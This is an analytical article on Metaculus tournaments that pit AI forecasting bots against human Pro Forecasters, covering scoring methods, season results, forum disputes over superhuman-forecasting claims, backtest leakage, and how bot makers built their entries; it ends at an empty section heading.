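# How the Metaculus tournaments of AI bots against human forecasters were received

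## What the tournaments measured and what Metaculus reported

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events by assigning probabilities to possible outcomes. A question might be whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before 15 March, or what petrol will cost in the United States in April. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, these differ from opinion poll questions because people can check the answers later, so users build up a track record. In July 2024 Metaculus began a series of tournaments for computer programs that forecast in the same way. It first called the series the AI Forecasting Benchmark and has since renamed it FutureEval.

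A bot is a program that uses one or more language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to research a question and submit a probability without human help. Outside developers enter bots for prize money ($50,000 in Spring 2026), and Metaculus enters simple bots of its own to compare models. The number of bots has grown from 55 in the first season to 274 in Summer 2026.

The human side is a team of ten Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus pays and selects for their records on the site. Every Pro has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro on more than 900. Metaculus estimates that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the site's forecasters. A Pro is not the same as a superforecaster, a term from Philip Tetlock's research that the firm Good Judgment Inc. has trademarked. Metaculus also has some commercial interest in how good the Pros look, since it offers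 their services to outside decision-makers on its *Pro Forecasters* page.

### How the comparison works

Each season Metaculus gives the bots several hundred questions and puts about a hundred of them to the Pros as well. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts come in. Metaculus explained why this matters when it published its method in September 2024, before the first results. It said that the answer can leak to the bot in a backtest, a trial on past events, and that several claims of superhuman forecasting rested on backtests. Bots and Pros cannot see each other's forecasts.

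The bots and the Pros forecast under different conditions. In Spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question, and the bots had an hour and a half at the end of those three days. The Pros therefore had far more time for research, but the bots always had the latest news. The Pros could also read one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The time limits have changed over the years. Bots had 24 hours per question in the first season, and in the second quarter of 2025 they had two hours and the Pros had two days.

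Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast. For yes-or-no questions it takes the median, for multiple-choice questions the median for each option, rescaled so that the options add up to 100%, and for numeric questions an average of the forecasters' probability distributions. All ten Pros are on the Pro team. The bot team consists of the ten bots that rank highest on questions the Pros did not receive, so that a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

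The result is a head-to-head score, which for each question is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. Below zero, the bots did worse. Suppose the bots say 80% and the Pros 90%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(80/90), or about −11.8. If it does not, the probabilities that count are 20% and 10%, and the bots score 100 × ln(20/10), or about +69.3. On a run of such questions the bots would usually lose a little and occasionally gain a lot. Were the events to happen 85% of the time, the teams would finish almost exactly level, even though the Pros had the better score on 85 questions in every hundred.

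Similarly, in Spring 2026 the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' average score was only −1.25 because, as Metaculus noted, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The margins need not have differed greatly. If the Pros won their questions by an average of 10 points, the bots would have had to win theirs by an average of about 14.

Coin flips illustrate the scale of these scores. A perfect forecaster would say 50% for every flip of a fair coin. A rival who said 42% or 58% at random would average about −1.25 against that forecaster. To average −20, roughly the bots' worst season, the rival would have to say 21% or 79%.

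A single question can move these averages a good deal. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes one from early 2025, on whether a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 of the site's open seasonal contest. The Pros knew that the two bots in the contest then ranked 277th and 299th, and they put the chance at 0.7%. The bots in the tournament failed to find those rankings and put it at 81%. The answer was yes. By these figures, the bots earned about 475 points, partly because they had missed the most relevant fact, and that was enough to shift a 96-question average by almost five. Metaculus had warned in September 2024 that forecasting tournaments contain far more statistical noise than most people expect. At that point, one of its own bots ranked 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in the head-to-head scores against the Pros.

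### Six results and their titles

Metaculus has published six comparisons. The confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true average scores that fit the data.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots in team | Metaculus's title (for Q3 2024, its main finding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 9 | Pros "significantly better than top bots" |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 1 | "Bots Are Closing The Gap" |
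| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 10 | "Human Pros Crush Bots" |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 10 | "Pros Maintain Clear Lead" |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 10 | "Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone" |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 (worked back from the p-value) | 10 | "Pros Beat Bots, Gap Remains Small" |

The series of Pro comparisons has a gap between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. Metaculus held a tournament with 134 bots in Fall 2025, and its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covers 39 of the developers, but there seems to have been no Pro comparison that season. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus synthesis from May of that year, includes only the four results up to Q2 2025, and the posts on both 2026 seasons go straight from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026. Metaculus has also written that it has run the comparison "every quarter since 2024",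 which does not match its own list. The bots' big improvement therefore came during a period of half a year or more when nobody was measuring it.

Of the five titles, "Bots Are Closing The Gap" has the weakest support. The bots' score rose by 2.4 points between Q3 and Q4 2024, but each result had a margin of error of about ten points either way. The title also compared a nine-bot median with a single bot. At the time, Metaculus shortlisted ten bots and kept whichever grouping had the most accurate median on the bot-only questions, which gave a team of nine in Q3 and only one bot, pgodzinai, in Q4. The next two seasons were both worse for the bots.

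For Q1 2025, Ben Wilson and John Bash of Metaculus switched to the simpler top-ten rule, which they chose before knowing the results. "Human Pros Crush Bots" is strong wording for an interval whose upper end is −7, but the pros' lead is not in doubt. Wilson and Bash found a probability of 0.0014 that chance alone would produce so large a difference between equally good teams. The following quarter's title, "Pros Maintain Clear Lead" (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*), fits its numbers best.

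Metaculus saw no clear trend in the first four scores and pointed out that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout, which lies inside all four intervals. It also had reasons to think that the bots were getting better even as their scores fell. Its simple bot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, dropped from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, which suggests that the other bots were improving (results for a similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much noisier). Metaculus suggested that the bots lost ground to the Pros because it introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025 and because the Pros had improved too. The Pros it asked attributed their improvement more to learning to work as a team than to AI tools.

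The change in the mix of question types explains little of the bots' recovery in 2026. Multiple-choice questions, the bots' worst type, made up 17 of the 93 shared questions in Q2 2025 and 9 of 99 in Spring 2026. If the Q2 questions had had the Spring mix, and the bots had scored the same on each type, their average would have risen only from −20.0 to about −18.7. The bots improved on every type, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple choice, and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric questions. The +3.5 needs some caution because it is based on a couple of dozen questions. Bots also have an advantage on some numeric questions, because a program can easily place all its probability on whole numbers while a person has to draw a curve on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed the problem.

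Conclusions about the series go out of date quickly, including Metaculus's own. In its May 2026 synthesis, Metaculus wrote that the Pros were ahead "by a large margin", and it repeated the phrase in a newsletter post, *FutureEval* (2026). This was a fair summary of the four results then public, but the latest of them came from questions asked about a year earlier. The Spring 2026 tournament had already closed on 15 April, and its results, published on 2 September, showed the bots almost level with the Pros.

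### Why "not significant" is not a tie

The title of Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, contains two claims, and the evidence for the second is much stronger. The Pros did finish ahead in the sample, but if the two teams were equally good, the Pros would still finish at least that far ahead about a quarter of the time (p = 0.247), so the result does not establish that they were the better team. The evidence that the gap shrank is that the intervals for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 do not come close to overlapping, and that all four earlier scores lie outside the Spring interval.

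It is unclear whether any gap remains. Metaculus rightly wrote that the Spring result "should not be confused with a tie". Given how much the scores varied from question to question, the Pros needed an average lead of about three points to pass the test. If their true lead were two points, a tournament of this size would miss it more often than not. Confirming a lead as small as 1.25 points would take about 800 shared questions, or eight seasons' worth. Failing to find a difference with 99 questions is therefore weak evidence that there is none, but it is decent evidence against a true Pro lead of more than about five points.

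*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average gap even closer to zero, but the estimate is less precise. The p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of roughly six points on either side, so the data fit a Pro lead of six points about as well as a bot lead of six. "Gap Remains Small" is a fair description of the estimate but not of the whole range. The one-point change between the two seasons is well within chance (p = 0.784), so it is not a sign of further progress. Pooling the two seasons gives a Pro lead of about one point, with a range from a Pro lead of four points to a bot lead of two.

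The p-values are not directly comparable across all seasons because Metaculus used one-sided tests for its main results in Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 but a two-sided test in Summer 2026. A one-sided test counts only the chance of a Pro lead this large, while a two-sided test counts the chance of an equally large difference in either direction, so its p-value is about twice as big. Spring's one-sided p-value of 0.247 would be about 0.49 in a two-sided test, which makes the rise to 0.935 in Summer smaller than it looks. Metaculus does not count Q4 2024 among the Pros' clear wins because its two-sided p-value was 0.079. Under the one-sided test Metaculus adopted later, the p-value would have been about 0.04, and the Pros' win would have been statistically significant.

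### Pros and bots as individuals

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions, and the humans look stronger in this ranking. In both Q1 and Q2 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In Spring 2026, nine of the ten did, and two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, finished narrowly ahead of the tenth. In Summer 2026, Wilson reported, only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros held six of the top ten places.

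Nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of GreeneiBot2 in Spring 2026, but the margins were small. The ranking uses peer scores, which compare each forecaster with all the others on the same question, so zero is average. The ninth-placed Pro averaged 20.57 and GreeneiBot2, right behind, averaged 20.49. The best Pro averaged 25.30, with a confidence interval that overlapped heavily with the bot's. The order also depends on total points, which penalises bots for the questions they skip. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16, better than six of the Pros, but answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth.

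Nearly every Pro beat every bot, yet the two teams came out almost even, partly because the bots gained from being combined. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undid the gain, and in Summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The Pros probably had less to gain from pooling because they had seen one another's forecasts and arguments before submitting their final forecasts. For the same reason, a Pro's individual score does not show how well that person would have done alone, and the ranking somewhat overstates how well the humans forecast as individuals.

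The fall from nine Pros to four is the most striking change between the two 2026 seasons, but it is easy to overstate. So many contestants had similar scores that a few points could reorder the top of the table. The summer season also had about a hundred more bots, each of which could have done well by luck. Because of this problem, Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous than the individual rankings.

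## Forum arguments over whether bots match the best forecasters

In September 2024, a month before Metaculus published its first result, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot searched the news, had GPT-4o list reasons why an event might or might not happen, and turned them into a probability. Its makers announced on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety, that it outperformed experienced human forecasters and did about as well as crowds of them. They argued that crowds are mostly superhuman and that the bot was superhuman in a similar sense.

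The claim rested on forecasts for 177 past Metaculus questions, which the bot's makers graded by Brier score. This is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with a perfect forecaster getting 0 and someone who always says 50% getting 0.25. FiveThirtyNine got 0.0999 and the Metaculus crowd 0.0952. The makers then applied Platt scaling, a statistical correction for habitual over- or underconfidence, which lowered the bot's score to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's.

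Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, ran the makers' code on 324 newer questions. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Some sets of questions are harder than others, so the two tests are best compared by how far the bot was from the crowd on the same questions. In the makers' test, the bot was within 0.005 of the crowd. In Halawi's, it was 0.054 worse, about halfway between the crowd and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. One commenter wanted somebody else to check the rerun before trusting it, which was reasonable for a result posted as a Twitter thread.

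People who tried the bot also got answers that no careful forecaster would give. It put the chance of Iran having a nuclear weapon at 35% before 2030 and 30% before 2040, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. It gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, which is impossible because all the Californian teams play in the same conference. A few such errors are weak evidence about the bot's average accuracy, but they did not help its makers' case.

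### How answers leak into a backtest

The makers put GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff at October 2023 and tested it on later events. Halawi found that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October. One of the Metaculus questions was about that change, so the model could have answered it from its training data instead of forecasting.

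It is harder to keep later information out of search results. The bot's makers relied on a search engine's date filter, so Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tried Google's by searching for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cut-off of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. One of the makers' own examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Habryka later found that the bot's code did look for a page's own record of its last update, though he doubted that such records were reliable.

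Even a perfect archive of old pages would leak information about what happened later. Commenters pointed out that articles whose predictions proved right attract more readers afterwards and rise in the search rankings, while many of the wrong ones fall or disappear. A bot that searches an old topic today therefore tends to find the better predictions first.

A Metaculus staff member joined the thread and invited anyone with a simple bot that could beat Metaculus forecasters to enter it in the tournament at Metaculus's expense. The staff member added that Metaculus had "completely solved" the leakage problem. When a user asked how, another guessed that Metaculus used questions about the future. The first user thought it odd to call this a solution, since nothing can leak from events that have not happened. But the use of future questions is the main reason live tournaments became the preferred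 evidence.

Live questions also stay usable as models change. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on unresolved questions and compares them with superforecasters. One stated motive was that newer models' training data already extended past the dates of the questions in Halawi's earlier work. But live evidence is slow and scarce. A backtest can cover hundreds of questions at once, while the Metaculus tournament takes months to produce about a hundred comparisons with the Pros.

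### FutureSearch's case against four papers

The most thorough critique came from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, in a September 2024 LessWrong post titled *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. FutureSearch began by disclosing a conflict of interest, writing that if thin wrappers around language models could forecast better than people, "this would obsolete a lot of our work". It proposed calling a bot superhuman if the bot consistently beats the crowd on a large number of randomly chosen questions from a good forecasting site, and argued that none of four recent papers, including FiveThirtyNine's, had shown this.

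Two of the objections can be checked with simple arithmetic. Schoenegger and colleagues had reported that the median forecast of 12 language models was about as accurate as a human crowd. They used 31 questions and counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who scored 0.271 would have counted as equivalent, despite doing worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Halawi's own earlier paper described its system as nearing the crowd's accuracy. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a difference of 0.03, but elsewhere the paper called 0.02 a large margin. FutureSearch still thought this paper was by far the best of the four.

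The other two papers had problems with the human side of the comparison. Hsieh and colleagues used prices from Manifold, a play-money betting site where many markets probably had few traders. The prices dated from 15 April 2024, but the models made their forecasts later, when more news was available. FiveThirtyNine beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, and FutureSearch asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had also been scaled.

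FutureSearch concluded that the bots of 2024 could be better than average human forecasters, or even experienced ones, but thought it very unlikely that any came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. This judgement deserves less weight than the arithmetic because it drew partly on the company's own informal tests and suited its commercial interest. The first tournament result, a few weeks later, supported the same conclusion.

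FutureSearch withdrew one of its post's criticisms of FiveThirtyNine after commenters showed that it had misread the paper. The user kqr objected that the crowd is itself superhuman and therefore too high a standard. FutureSearch replied that a few very good individuals do about as well as the crowd, and that the comparison came from the papers. Another user suggested that the crowd is accurate partly because recent forecasts get more weight, in which case a bot could match it partly by having read the latest news. This is also a reason for some caution about the tournament, because the bots there had the latest news.

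### Metaculus's position before the 2026 results

In May 2026, Metaculus took a similar position in its synthesis of 11 analyses. It wrote that nobody had tested claims that bots match superforecasters rigorously enough to rule out leaks or statistical noise. It relied on FutureSearch's post for its criticism of three of the papers.

It gave the most credit to the report on AIA Forecaster. On two rounds of ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The report found leaks in 1.65% of search results. It also described a live test in August 2025, which compared the system with market prices rather than superforecasters. That test covered only 64 betting markets, which the report acknowledged was too few to separate the system from the market prices. The 0.003 lead over superforecasters is thin,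 and leaks could account for all of it if they turned a 50% guess into a certainty on one question in eighty.

Metaculus objected to treating backtests as proof that bots match the best forecasters, but it noted that several bots whose developers had used backtests with strict cut-offs went on to do well on live questions.

The synthesis's second argument, that parity claims contradicted the live leaderboards, was soon outdated. Metaculus expected that bots might soon approach the level of an individual Pro, but not the Pro team. The Spring 2026 results, published in September, showed nearly the reverse, as the bots had almost caught up as a team but not as individuals. In the meantime, others had kept quoting the older verdict. *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026 by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, cited Metaculus's by then outdated phrase about the Pros' lead, "by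 a large margin", as evidence against parity.

### What outsiders did with the tournament data

In June 2025 a LessWrong user combined the tournament results with ForecastBench scores to estimate when AI would match top human forecasters. The estimates varied widely. ForecastBench had reported that scores improved with the amount of computation used in training, and on that trend parity was close, since the Grok 3 model had already used about 70% of the computation needed. A line through the best scores by release date reached the superforecasters in December 2028, or in May 2034 if it included only resolved questions. Each of those lines went through three data points, and the user warned readers not to take them seriously. The tournament results did little to narrow the estimates, because the bots had just lost ground to the Pros.

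A bot builder commented that ForecastBench probably understated what AI could do, because better scaffolds (the code around a model that organises its searches and repeated forecasts) could quickly bring large gains. The builder was therefore watching the Metaculus tournaments more closely. The author agreed but noted that, apart from the head-to-head scores, the tournaments offered no direct comparison with top humans, whereas ForecastBench had clear human baselines. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion about scaffolds from the Q1 2025 results, where Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered most and that everything built on top of it added only marginal gains.

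In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), Lu, an economist at George Mason University, tested 12 models on 464 questions from two quarters of the tournament in 2024. For 334 of them, Lu collected the news articles afterwards, with a date filter. For the other 130, Lu had collected the articles on the day each question opened, which removes one source of leaks. The models did about equally well on both sets. The best model on the larger set, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.1352. Lu gave the Pros' score as 0.0225 and concluded that the models still fell far short of experts.

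The gap of 0.11 appears to come from comparing an average with a median. The figure for o3 looks like an average over all questions, while Lu labels 0.0225 as the Pros' median, which means they were 15 percentage points away from the outcome on a typical question. A few bad misses can raise an average considerably but barely change a median. Lu's table also gives the Pros' average as 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, but the Pros answered only 157 of the 334 questions, so this comparison isn't like-for-like either. On the smaller set, the Pros averaged 0.1222 on 41 questions and the best model averaged 0.1307 on all 130, a difference well within the noise.

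Lu's conclusion was probably still right for 2025, but the evidence for it comes from that year's second-quarter Metaculus tournament. Metaculus's simple bot running o3 finished second of 96 bots, and the Pros clearly won the season.

The results posts drew little discussion. On Metaculus's site, the first had 13 comments and the next three had 9, 3 and 6. The May 2026 synthesis had none, and the Wilson post on Spring 2026, which reported the largest change in the series, had one. On LessWrong, the spring post had no comments a week after the results came out, and Wilson's summer post had none in its first days. The announcement of FiveThirtyNine had drawn dozens. One reader later returned to that thread to report that humans were still beating the bots on questions with no possibility of leaks, according to the Q1 2025 results.

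### Two objections about fairness

The Forecasting Research Institute updated its benchmark, ForecastBench, in October 2025. At the time, a commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, called the benchmark's main comparison a bit unfair because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The commenter proposed comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

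Metaculus compares teams, so the objection applies only to Q4 2024, when the bot team was a single bot. Even then the objection is fairly weak, because Metaculus had found no larger team that did better. The bots also gained only a few points from pooling in Spring 2026, far less than their deficits in 2025.

Ben Stewart raised a different worry in a short EA Forum post in 2026. Stewart had been excited by projections that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, but noticed that the top systems on ForecastBench could see the human crowd's forecast. Stewart thought an AI that needs a human forecast to start from would be only about a tenth as useful, because the appeal was getting good answers to questions nobody had asked before. Stewart could not tell whether Metaculus hid the crowd's forecasts from its bots. One reply pointed to results in the ForecastBench paper for models that had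 only news summaries. Access to the crowd's forecast improved a model's accuracy by roughly the difference between the median member of the public and the median superforecaster.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how access to the market price affects scores on the half of ForecastBench's questions that come from betting markets and forecasting sites. The maximum score is 100, and always forecasting 50% earns 50. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9, so nearly all of these models' apparent skill came from the price. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI system 76.6. The superforecasters had also seen the price, so the comparison between people and machines is fairer than it first looks. Stewart's point about usefulness still stands, because nobody has tested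 the leading systems both with and without the price.

This form of the objection does not apply to the contest between bots and Pros, because the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Wilson and Bash reported that in Q1 2025, when the bots received some questions from the site's open seasonal contest, Metaculus hid the forecasts on those questions too. A bot or a Pro searching the web might still come across a betting market on a similar question.

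### Projected dates and what happened

By May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Lu's projected it for some time before May 2027, and Metaculus's for around June 2027. All three assumed that progress would be linear.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this result four months before the central estimate for parity and well within the estimated interval, though the human forecasts in the comparison dated from July 2024.

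Metaculus projected June 2027 as the date when its own baseline bots, which give every model the same short prompt, would beat the Pros. The date looks far too cautious if it is compared with the Spring 2026 tournament, which ended 14 months earlier and in which the bot team came within about a point of the Pros. But that team consisted of other developers' more elaborate bots. The best baseline bot trailed the Pros by about 16 points per question and came 18th of 173 that season, and none made the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together. The projection for simple bots may therefore still prove about right. Metaculus had also warned that better scaffolds could bring parity sooner than it projected.

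The LessWrong user who combined the trends in June 2025 has come closest so far, with a median estimate of mid-2026 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2030. The user chose that estimate by judgment rather than taking it from any of the fitted lines. They thought the data alone suggested a later date, but chose an earlier one because they expected developers to put much more effort into scaffolds soon.

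## What bot makers said about their own entries

Jan Flatley-Feldman has published the code of nostreambot, which came ninth in Fall 2025 and eleventh in Spring 2026, the highest place for an open-source entry in both seasons. According to Metaculus, the bot first collects news from AskNews, a news search service, and from xAI's Grok model, which searches the web. It then gets a forecast from each of several leading models and submits the median. Flatley-Feldman also made Grok one of the forecasters because its forecasts are less correlated with those of the other models. A median removes errors that only one or two models make, but not a misreading that all of them share.

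Metaculus asks for a whole probability distribution on numeric questions rather than one number, so the bot draws a smooth curve through a handful of points. Flatley-Feldman took this method from another open-source bot, Panshul42. The project's page, No-Stream's *Metaculus Forecasting Bot*, also describes a tool for testing new combinations of models on forecasts those models have already made, which saves paying for new ones.

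Some of the bot's losses had little to do with forecasting. Metaculus (2026) reported from Flatley-Feldman's retrospective that a single units error (such as confusing millions with billions) cost 80 points on one question, and that ten missed questions cost about 150. The tournament ranks bots by total points, so a bot that usually earns 15 points a question misses out on about 15 each time it doesn't submit a forecast. The two losses total about 230 points, enough to have lifted the tenth-placed bot of Spring 2026 to eighth.

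Other makers lost points in similar ways. Metaculus's *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* contains anonymous answers from 37 of them. One lost 90 points because the bot did not apply the rule that Metaculus questions assume the event has not happened yet. A bot without that rule may find a similar earlier event in the news, treat the question as settled and answer 99%. Metaculus's baseline bots have a line in their prompt to prevent this. Another maker added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions. The bot then answered 50% to everything without warning.

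### How the winners built their bots

The winner of Spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, is not open source, but its maker has described how it works. The bot searches several services at once and takes screenshots, for GPT-5 to read, of the web pages that will settle a question. It makes several forecasts, combines them and checks that the result meets Metaculus's rules. The screenshots seem sensible, since the latest official figure is often the best clue to the next one. One of the anonymous makers traced many errors to "not having the latest specific relevant value".

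Metaculus passed the description on but did not say that any part of it explained the win. That was wise, because the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question and none was clearly better than the rest. Their success does not look like pure luck, though. Three of the five bots that Metaculus listed as the top prize winners of Q4 2024, pgodzinai, GreeneiBot2 and manticAI, were in the top ten again in Spring 2026.

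Panshul42, which won in Q2 2025, writes two research reports for each question. One covers how often similar things have happened (the outside view) and the other covers what is particular to this case (the inside view). Its maker told Metaculus that he had replaced ready-made search services with a six- or seven-step process in which the bot runs Google searches and reads the pages itself. Three different models then make five forecasts. He improved the bot mainly by reading its output and using his judgement. He occasionally checked it against the Community Prediction, the median forecast of all Metaculus users, on about 35 questions at a time. The Q4 2024 winner, pgodzinai, also has quite a few parts, and its maker built it in under 40 hours, according to a comment under Metaculus's results for that quarter.

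Mantic, the company behind manticAI, worked with Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, to train a model specifically to forecast. According to Metaculus's summary of their write-up, training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from Q2 2025. A forecaster who knows nothing would score zero. The trained model matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best combination the companies found included both, along with GPT-5 and Grok 4. But the test was a backtest, and Mantic had not used that combination live. Its bot's good tournament results may not have involved the trained model, so they are not evidence that the training worked.

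FutureSearch, which in 2024 criticised claims based on backtests, now develops its own bot mostly on questions whose answers are known. This is consistent with its earlier criticism, because it uses old questions only for development and treats live tournaments as the proper test. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the bot was first of 163 in the Summer 2026 tournament at the time of writing and had won the latest MiniBench, a contest with automatically generated questions that resolve quickly. FutureSearch sells forecasting, so it has an incentive to publish while its bot is in first place. In the spring, the bot came 41st after answering only 51 questions, although its average was good enough for the top five.

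### Conflicting advice

Bot makers disagreed about whether to adjust the probabilities their models produced. One reported in Metaculus's Spring collection that "calibration worked". Another tried extremizing, which moves probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, and then removed it. A third stopped using both extremizing and its opposite, hedging, halfway through the season because they seemed to do more harm than good.

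These makers may all have been right about their own bots. Extremizing helps a bot that is too cautious and hurts one that is already overconfident, but a fixed rule applies the same correction to both. Platt scaling instead estimates the size and direction of the correction from past results. When Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by an average of 0.016, a small gain but one very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

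The makers also differed on whether complexity helped. One came 20th in Fall 2025 with a fairly simple bot, then added extremizing, a blend with the crowd's forecasts and several other features, and fell to about 63rd. That fall is hard to interpret because the maker changed many things at once. One change was a rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when it found too little research, and missed questions alone could have lowered its rank by many places. Another maker started with 13 model roles, including a proponent and an opponent, and found that two models gave better results for the money. But a third wrote that "debate is powerful".

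Bot makers also gave conflicting reports on newer models. One blamed a disappointing season on switching partway through to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. Another found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had helped more than any change to the prompt. Both accounts could be true, because the gap in ability between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 was far larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and the model it replaced.

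Metaculus published bot makers' advice from Fall 2025 on 1 May 2026. In its later summary, Metaculus said that several makers had cut the number of forecasts per question to save money and regretted it. One winner thought giving models different personalities had been a mistake. Metaculus had also tried this, with an informal bot and an unpublished experiment on 30 questions, and found little or no benefit.

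Few makers could run a proper comparison, in which two versions of a bot differ in one respect and answer the same questions. In Abstraction's *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, a superforecaster said the first job was to make testing affordable. Cheaper models and shorter prompts cut the cost per question from $0.109 to $0.004 but were expected to reduce accuracy. Backtests give results without a wait, but Entropic Thoughts' *The Making of a Forecasting Bot* describes keeping later information out of them as virtually impossible, which left it unclear how well the new bot would do.

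Metaculus compared different versions of its own baseline bots. In Spring 2026 it entered eight models in two versions each, one set to reason for longer, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight pairs. Metaculus reported no clear winner among eleven bots that shared a model but used different search methods. In Fall 2025, it tested a prompt that it had optimised to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The optimised prompt had brought them closer than the ordinary prompt did, but on about 350 live questions it averaged 2.76 points, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt.

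### What the surveys found

Metaculus also surveyed the bot makers and compared their answers with their bots' scores. The table gives correlations from Metaculus's summary of the Fall 2025 survey, which had 39 responses, and from its *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers Spring 2026. A correlation of zero means no relationship, and +1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
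|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more time on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Capping very high and low probabilities | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating how often similar events happen | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Testing against the Community Prediction | −0.32 (prize winners only) | +0.17 |

The results changed a good deal between Fall and Spring. Capping was the strongest predictor among the Fall winners but had no predictive value in Spring. The Fall figures cover only winners and the Spring figures cover all eligible respondents, so they are not quite comparable, but differences this large suggest that some of the Fall findings were noise.

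False leads of this kind are likely when researchers test many features. A result usually counts as significant if a useless feature would look that strong less than one time in twenty, so testing 33 useless features should produce one or two significant results. Metaculus tested 33 features in the Spring survey, and four were significant. If the tests were independent and none of the features mattered, four or more would be significant about 8% of the time.

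After Metaculus corrected for the number of tests, none of the four correlations remained significant. The strongest was with the use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (r = 0.42, p = 0.007). To pass on its own as the best of 33, it would have needed a p-value of about 0.0015. Only about 40 of the 58 bots with survey responses had answered enough questions for the analysis, and in a sample that small a correlation must be close to 0.5 to reach that level. The survey could therefore have missed quite useful practices, and a null result is not a reason to abandon one.

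Having bots check similar questions looked promising in both seasons. In Fall, 34% of winners and no non-winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved. In Spring, checking similar questions or prediction markets had a 0.34 correlation with score. One of the anonymous makers named checking markets as one of the two most useful additions to their bot. Some bots deliberately look for other people's forecasts, which gives some support to Ben Stewart's worry that AI forecasters depend on human ones.

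The survey also overrepresents winners. They had to answer to receive their prizes, and 30 of the 37 are in the Spring analysis, compared with 18 of the 96 other makers. If many weak bots used the same methods as the winners and their makers did not reply, those methods will look better than they are. Metaculus had tried to fix this in the Fall by making the survey compulsory for everyone and warning that anyone who did not answer would be ineligible for Spring prizes, but only ten non-winners responded.

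The makers' answers may also be unreliable. One maker reported "extremizing" numeric forecasts by widening the distribution, which makes a forecast less extreme. A survey question about extremizing could easily put such a bot in the wrong group.

### From better models to better scaffolds

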